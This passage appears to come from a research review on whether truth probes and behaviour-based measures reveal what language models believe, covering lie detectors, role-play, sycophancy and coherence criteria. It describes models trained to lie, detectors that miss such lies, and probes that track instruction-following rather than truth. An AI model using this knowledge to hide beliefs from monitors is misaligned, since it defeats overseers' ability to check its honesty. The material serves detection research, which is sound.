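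They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. This table compares lies that a prompt asked for with lies that the researchers had trained into the models (median results):

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
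| Apollo probe, read over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained lies. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not (AUROC 0.75), but its classifications at the chosen threshold were hardly better than guessing. The researchers had set that threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies counted as lies, and it evidently didn't suit these models.

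The two probes seem to have done badly for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt to make the original models hide what they assumed about gender, the Apollo probe also did badly, so it may be unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the same prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify what the model believed, so the test favoured this detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reaches its reply, so some replies counted as lies may have been sincere.

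The study therefore doesn't give an exact failure rate for probes, but it shows that a probe can miss a lie even when the model's reasoning and its behaviour on other tasks suggest a belief that contradicts its answer. Agreement between a probe and an answer is thus weak evidence that the answer is sincere.

### Does a model believe what it says in a role?

Role-play can also change the answer. Asking a model to speak as Charles Darwin may produce the claim that light travels through the aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines whether a truth probe's reading changes along with such statements.

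The study used 15 historical characters and tested false claims that each would have believed. It placed probe readings on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. There were also two tests of behaviour. In one, the model had already made the false claim and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the model had to answer a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

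| Training | Rise in probe reading | Model defends the claim | Model reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, which also uses a written description of the character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on something harmful, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. The false claims in that row are different and include denials of historical atrocities.

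After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke convincingly as the character, but the probe's reading barely rose, and the model usually gave up the character's false claims when challenged. It didn't give in to every challenge. It defended 65% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted. The probe's score also helped somewhat to predict which false claims the model would defend. The model defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. Here, the model's behaviour supports the probe's reading that the model doesn't accept what it says in the role.

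The results for Open Character Training are less clear. The model defended its false claims about as often as the misaligned one did, but the probe's reading rose less than half as much. The model mostly believes the claims if we judge by the challenges, but mostly doesn't if we judge by the probe.

The probe's readings were also less decisive than the small rises suggest. After ordinary fine-tuning, the false claims that a character would have believed averaged 0.43, not far below the midpoint, while true claims from the same period averaged 0.86. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. They also placed the statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the probe wasn't reading claims made by the model.

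### What the probe may be following instead

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested claims that the models had made themselves. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 replies. They defined a model's default belief as the view it consistently expressed as a helpful assistant, and kept only questions on which that view was correct.

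They then applied eight probes from earlier work. Most did well when each reply followed its original system prompt, the instruction that sets the role. But in that test, all true replies followed the assistant's prompt and all false replies followed a role's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both kinds of reply after the same role's prompt.

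Three further tests set truth against another property:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes more probable than the true one.
- The character's belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, without asking the model to say it.
- Compliance: the model has to give its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it.

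These are AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Original prompts | Same role's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
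| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes in this table mostly ranked "[11]" above "(13)" and ordered similar pairs the same way. If one of them scores a reply as false, it may be detecting that the reply breaks an instruction. When the model was prompted with the same role, the Did-You-Lie probe mostly scored the character's claims as true, so it would rarely have disagreed with the false answers.

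Von Klinski and colleagues' results for a truth probe trained on plain text also bear on the historical role-play experiment, which used a similar probe. Their probe had an AUROC of only 0.628 on replies presented with the original prompts, but adapting the training to chat format raised this to 0.899. The historical study's probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 on ordinary statements in chat format, so the format alone may not have caused serious trouble there. But that check didn't cover claims made in a role.

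The new probe's training set includes questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, which prevents the probe from relying on likelihood or compliance. Its perfect scores on the three tests are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers say. Its score of 0.976 when true and false replies followed the same role's prompt is more informative, because the training set contained no such roles. Other misleading properties probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 in the same-role comparison.

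A probe may also respond to earlier turns in a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, then kept the probe fixed while the user replied. The user asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or called it wrong and gave a different one.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose both when a wrong answer became correct and when it stayed wrong. In the main test of repeated errors, it rose on 79 of 80 distinct questions. Tran concludes that the reading follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true. If so, a rising reading would be poor evidence that the model had found a reason to believe its answer.

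Another possible explanation is that the probe still tracks correctness while the second turn pushes most readings upwards, which would fit the fall in readings when a correct answer became wrong. Tran found a larger rise with this probe than with one trained on shuffled labels. That makes a shift in every direction less likely but doesn't rule out one along the probe's direction. The result also held on Qwen2.5-7B for questions outside the probe's training set, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not on four other models.

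The other measures didn't agree with one another either. As the conversation with Qwen2.5-7B continued, the confidence it stated in words fell, while the probability of its answer text often rose. P(True) hardly changed unless the user suggested a wrong answer. A probe can therefore disagree with one measure of the model's confidence and agree with another.

### Which disagreements support an unstated belief?

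The quirky models and the lightly trained historical characters provide the best evidence. In both cases, researchers had caused the false answers, so there was good reason to expect unstated beliefs before anyone used a probe. As the calculation with 1,000 questions showed, this makes a disagreement much more likely to reflect an unstated belief. The quirky models also gave the answer the probe had indicated when the prompt said "Alice", and the historical characters did so when a user challenged them.

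That second kind of support comes from the model's answers rather than from the probe. If a model gave the same false answer in every context and always reasoned from it, nothing in its behaviour would confirm that the probe had found a contrary belief. The researcher would have to rely on how well the probe had worked in other cases, which is risky because the lie detectors performed worse on trained models.

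A disagreement in ordinary question answering is much weaker evidence. If either readout is near 0.5, the model may have no settled belief. If both are confident, the model's answer might still change with a better prompt or a corrected threshold, and the probe might be tracking compliance or likelihood instead of truth. The disagreement would be stronger evidence if several probes trained on different data assigned the claim the same truth value, each had passed tests where truth conflicts with such properties, and the model relied on that value in its reasoning. Higher average accuracy for the probe isn't enough, because it can come from labelled training examples or from information that the answer doesn't use.

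## What more is needed before a consistent reading counts as a belief?

To count as a belief, a consistent reading should also be right about obvious facts, work across topics and influence what the model does, because even a perfectly consistent reading can have little relation to what the model takes to be true. Probes have met some of these conditions on simple statements, but the evidence that models use the information probes read is narrow. Researchers can also infer beliefs from many of a model's answers, and for capable models, beliefs inferred this way predict behaviour well.

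### Four criteria

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability theory, gives the same verdict on sentences with the same meaning, and also covers compound sentences.
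- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

All four come in degrees.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false. They argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, which mostly true beliefs do. They compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one has to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But a test of accuracy needs settled facts, for which many other properties coincide with truth, such as acceptance by the scientific community.

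A readout can meet either of the first two criteria without meeting the other. On LLaMA 30b, the supervised probe was accurate on plain facts but contradicted itself on many negations, while the CCS probe almost never contradicted itself but did little better than guessing.

### Coherence across many claims

Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence alone is too weak a requirement because too many things other than belief satisfy it. One of their examples is truth in some other possible world. If a probe read out what is true in a world where spiders are insects and everything else fits with that, its readings would be logically consistent, however many claims one tested.

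Hess and Levine propose looking for functions of the hidden state that obey the laws of probability across many related claims. A negation test can miss incoherence between such claims. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to "Vienna lies on the Danube", 0.9 to "Copper conducts electricity" and 0.6 to the two joined by "and", and gives each negation the remaining probability. The probe passes the negation test, but 0.6 is too low for the combined claim. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that both are true is at least 80%.

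To measure such failures, they look for the coherent probabilities p closest to the probe's outputs q:

L*(q) = min over coherent p of Σ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where ℓ measures the distance between two probabilities. With ℓ = 2(p − q)², the closest coherent values in the example are 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, and L* is about 0.027. For a single claim and its negation, this choice of ℓ gives (q₁ + q₂ − 1)², exactly the consistency loss of CCS. The proposal therefore generalises CCS. It would train several probes on different layers, with several wordings of each claim, and minimise L* over all their outputs together with a penalty for indecision.

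Testing more laws would exclude many of the arbitrary features that Farquhar and colleagues showed can satisfy CCS. For example, a probe for whether a sentence has an even number of letters can pass a negation test, but it won't follow the rule for "and". A probe that tracks what is true in the other possible world would still pass. Hess and Levine illustrate the geometry with the claims "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". The coherent probabilities for these claims form a tetrahedron whose corners are the four kinds of day: warm and rainy, only warm, only rainy, or neither. A small L* means that the probe's outputs are close to this tetrahedron, but we can't tell from it which corner matches today's weather.

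This is a proposal, not an experiment. As with CCS, a fair test would have to use relations that training left out.

A high L* would be hard to interpret. Hess and Levine suggest it could mean that the model has no beliefs about these claims, or that the probes missed them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* treats departures from coherence as something to study rather than a reason to give up the framework.

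### Does the model use what the probe reads?

To test whether LLaMA-2 models use the information a probe reads, Marks and Tegmark changed the models' hidden states. They gave each model two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is: FALSE", followed by a new statement about a Spanish word to label. When the new statement was false, they added a shift along the probe's direction to the hidden states over its last word and full stop. They sized the shift to move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. When the new statement was true, they subtracted the same shift.

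They recorded d, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements, the effect of the shift is

(d after the shift − d before) / (d for true statements − d for false statements).

Suppose d is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the latter to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model now calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. These are some of the results:

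| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
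| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions learned from sentences about cities changed the models' verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, often almost completely. This is good evidence that the models use something along these directions when they label statements true or false.

The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the model's outputs differed greatly. On the 13B model, the difference of means had an effect of 0.77, compared with 0.13 for logistic regression. CCS, which is trained for consistency, also had less effect than the difference of means. A probe's accuracy can rise while its effect on the outputs falls. When Marks and Tegmark added "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y", the probes became more accurate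 on the Spanish statements, but the difference-of-means effect on the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

The last row of the table is an example of use without accuracy. The direction from likely to unlikely text strongly influenced the verdicts, although probes trained on such text are poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark suspect that it had this effect because likely Spanish statements are nearly always true. If so, the experiment doesn't fully separate truth from plausibility. Repeating it on negated Spanish statements, where truth and plausibility diverge, would be a stricter test.

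The use criterion also covers more than the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a shift made the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending the umbrella. Such tests are difficult because the right change depends on the model's goal. A model with the goal of misleading the user would also do better with true beliefs, but it would give different advice. Schouten and colleagues' intervention on premises was a partial step toward such a test, but it didn't measure the model's answer.

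### Why decodable information may go unused

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and both are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If the later layers use only the first entry, a probe on the second is perfectly accurate, but changing the second entry doesn't affect the output. A real hidden state has thousands of entries, so it could contain many such unused copies.

In models simple enough to check, probes have recovered information that the model hardly uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, a distance, and the most recent bracket still open (the top of the stack). Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected performance, but blocking the model's attention to the top of the stack destroyed it.

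A probe can also miss information that affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the hidden state that belong to the objects changed the model's answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

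For truth probes, the most direct evidence comes from *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which studied the probe of Bürger and colleagues. It broke the hidden states down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Removing the features closest in direction to the probe rarely changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. A feature can match the probe's direction well and still be active too rarely to matter. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a feature to show that the model uses it, because a shared direction with the probe isn't enough.

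### One truth direction or several?

Uniformity matters in practice because people train a probe on claims they already know to be true or false, but it would be most useful on claims whose truth they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject area would still have beliefs in a sense, but nobody could read them all with one probe.

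In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

Linear probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

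Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed to transfer to two kinds of lying. To produce sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They matched cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own. The probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at telling these apart. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to detect belief. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees, the model might become less sure of its answer, and then switching isn't quite a lie.

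The other failure came when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The dataset counts a true statement as a lie in this case, because the user expects a false one. Probes again transferred poorly, and one trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. But a probe for belief shouldn't reproduce these labels, since a true statement is still true when the speaker has promised to lie.

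A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain a range of truth directions, from some that work in every domain to others that work in a single domain. They found the specialised directions by removing the general ones from the hidden states and then training new probes for each domain. These probes were accurate on their own domain but near chance on others.

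But joint training doesn't prove that the model has one general truth feature. Suppose it stores truth about cities along a direction d₁ and truth about animals along a perpendicular direction d₂. A statement about cities with truth value t (1 or −1) has the hidden state t·d₁, and one about animals has t·d₂. A probe along d₁ + d₂ scores them t|d₁|² and t|d₂|², so it classifies both correctly even though the model has two separate features. Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation of their general direction.

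A probe along the general truth direction G of Bürger and colleagues might also read either a single feature or the sum of two, and its accuracy can't show which. True and false affirmative statements differ along G + P, and true and false negated statements differ along G − P. If G and P are equally long and at right angles, then G + P and G − P are too, so they could be two separate features that add up to 2G.

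Interventions could help to settle whether a consistent reading counts as a belief, by testing whether the model uses it. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions and compared the log probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction therefore gives a uniform reading, but it isn't clear that the model uses it. Both effects are tiny, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The test also favoured directions learned from factual statements, because the general one partly reflects sycophancy.

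Post-training also seems to affect uniformity. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth, excluding ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70B and 8B base models. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively.

### Inferring a belief from behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. We can learn how likely a person thinks an event is by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and may have no preference for them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer models hypothetical bets anyway and ask whether the responses are consistent enough that some can be predicted from others.

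The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. Models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case, a model gave 16 responses: one numerical probability, two rougher judgments of likelihood, and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

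Twelve of the decisions presented the same choice in different ways. A bet that wins r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability p of illness satisfies

p·r − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/(r + 1).

For r = 2, this means p > 1/3. Other prompts gave this threshold directly or described missing an ill patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. If a model has a single degree of belief and follows the instructions, it should decide the same way in all three versions.

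Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden degree of belief z between 0 and 1, and that the chance of deciding "yes" on decision j is

σ(αⱼ + βⱼ·logit(z)), where logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)) and βⱼ > 0.

With α = 1.4 and β = 2, for example, a model says yes about 20% of the time at z = 0.2, half the time at z = 0.33 and about 90% of the time at z = 0.6. They infer z from some of the responses and use it to predict the rest.

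The prediction worked well for the most capable models, with a generalised AUROC (how often it ranked two cases in the right order) between 0.8 and 0.95. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve it. Weaker models were less predictable and more affected by the presentation. They often required a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet.

The model's stated probability alone predicted nearly as well as all its other responses together. For the best models, it had over 90% of the other responses' predictive power, measured as accuracy above the 50% expected by chance. For example, if the other responses together rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 87%, the share is 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

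### Which has the better claim?

The evidence currently favours beliefs inferred from behaviour over truth probes for predicting what a capable model will decide. Smolin and Wilder tested such beliefs on many kinds of decision, while researchers have mostly tested truth probes against labels.

Their test leaves out the kind of consistency that matters most here, though. None of the 16 prompts asks for the probability that the patient is healthy. A model that assigned 0.8 to both illness and health could still make perfectly predictable decisions about illness. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying, comes closer because it counts a model as having a belief only when its answers to related questions agree. Larger models pass this check more often.

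Behaviour can also mislead when a model hides what it believes. If the model kept up the same pretence in every response, the inferred z would be the belief it pretends to have. A probe might still detect a different belief, as probes did in the models trained to answer wrongly, and this is the main reason to keep examining hidden states.

To compare the two, researchers could infer z from the probe's reading alone, from the stated probability alone and from both, then see which best predicts the remaining decisions. A probe trained on these patients' diagnoses could learn to predict kidney disease from information that the model doesn't use, so its reading could be accurate about the patients without reflecting the model's belief. It would be better to train the probe on settled facts in other domains, but this works only if the truth direction is reasonably uniform across domains.

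*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds a check that works however the belief was measured. If a reading contains all the model's information about an outcome, also knowing the model's decisions shouldn't improve predictions of that outcome. Suppose that among patients with a reading of 0.3, 40% of those the model chose to screen turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others. The model must then have used information that the reading missed.

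Intervening on the hidden states would add causal evidence. If the probe's direction represents the belief behind all the responses, shifting the hidden states along it should change the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions together. If only the stated probability changed, the direction would more likely be involved in producing that number than in representing a belief behind all three.

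Two readouts that agree now may differ once new evidence arrives. Someone who has seen 6 successes in 8 trials and someone who has seen 48 in 64 both estimate a success rate of 75%. After four failures, the first estimate falls to 50% and the second only to 71%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open models for this difference and found that the weight of a belief depended on how the model had acquired it. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had the same weight as a few dozen observations written out individually, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. A comparison between a probe and behaviour should therefore also track how both change as evidence comes in.

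### Perhaps there is no single belief

All of this assumes that the model has one belief to find. Hess and Levine suspect that a model's beliefs, when it has any, come from internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. One rule might respond to the close association between Vienna and the Danube, and another to the word "not". If a probe picked up the first and the answer depended on the second, their disagreement wouldn't show that the model privately believes one thing and says another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets their criteria, and think that talking about beliefs would then be much less helpful.

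A model's beliefs may also be specific to a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. A run with different reasoning still predicted decisions somewhat, but usually less well than the same run did. A probe applied before the reasoning could therefore disagree with an answer given after it because the model changed its assessment in between.

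The success of a single z is evidence against the idea that capable models have no unified beliefs, at least for direct questions about one event. It doesn't rule out conflicts elsewhere. If a model had two competing assessments, better probes and prompts wouldn't make the readouts converge. Each readout would keep predicting a different part of the model's behaviour. For example, the probe might predict the model's reasoning in later steps, while the answer might predict its replies to direct questions.
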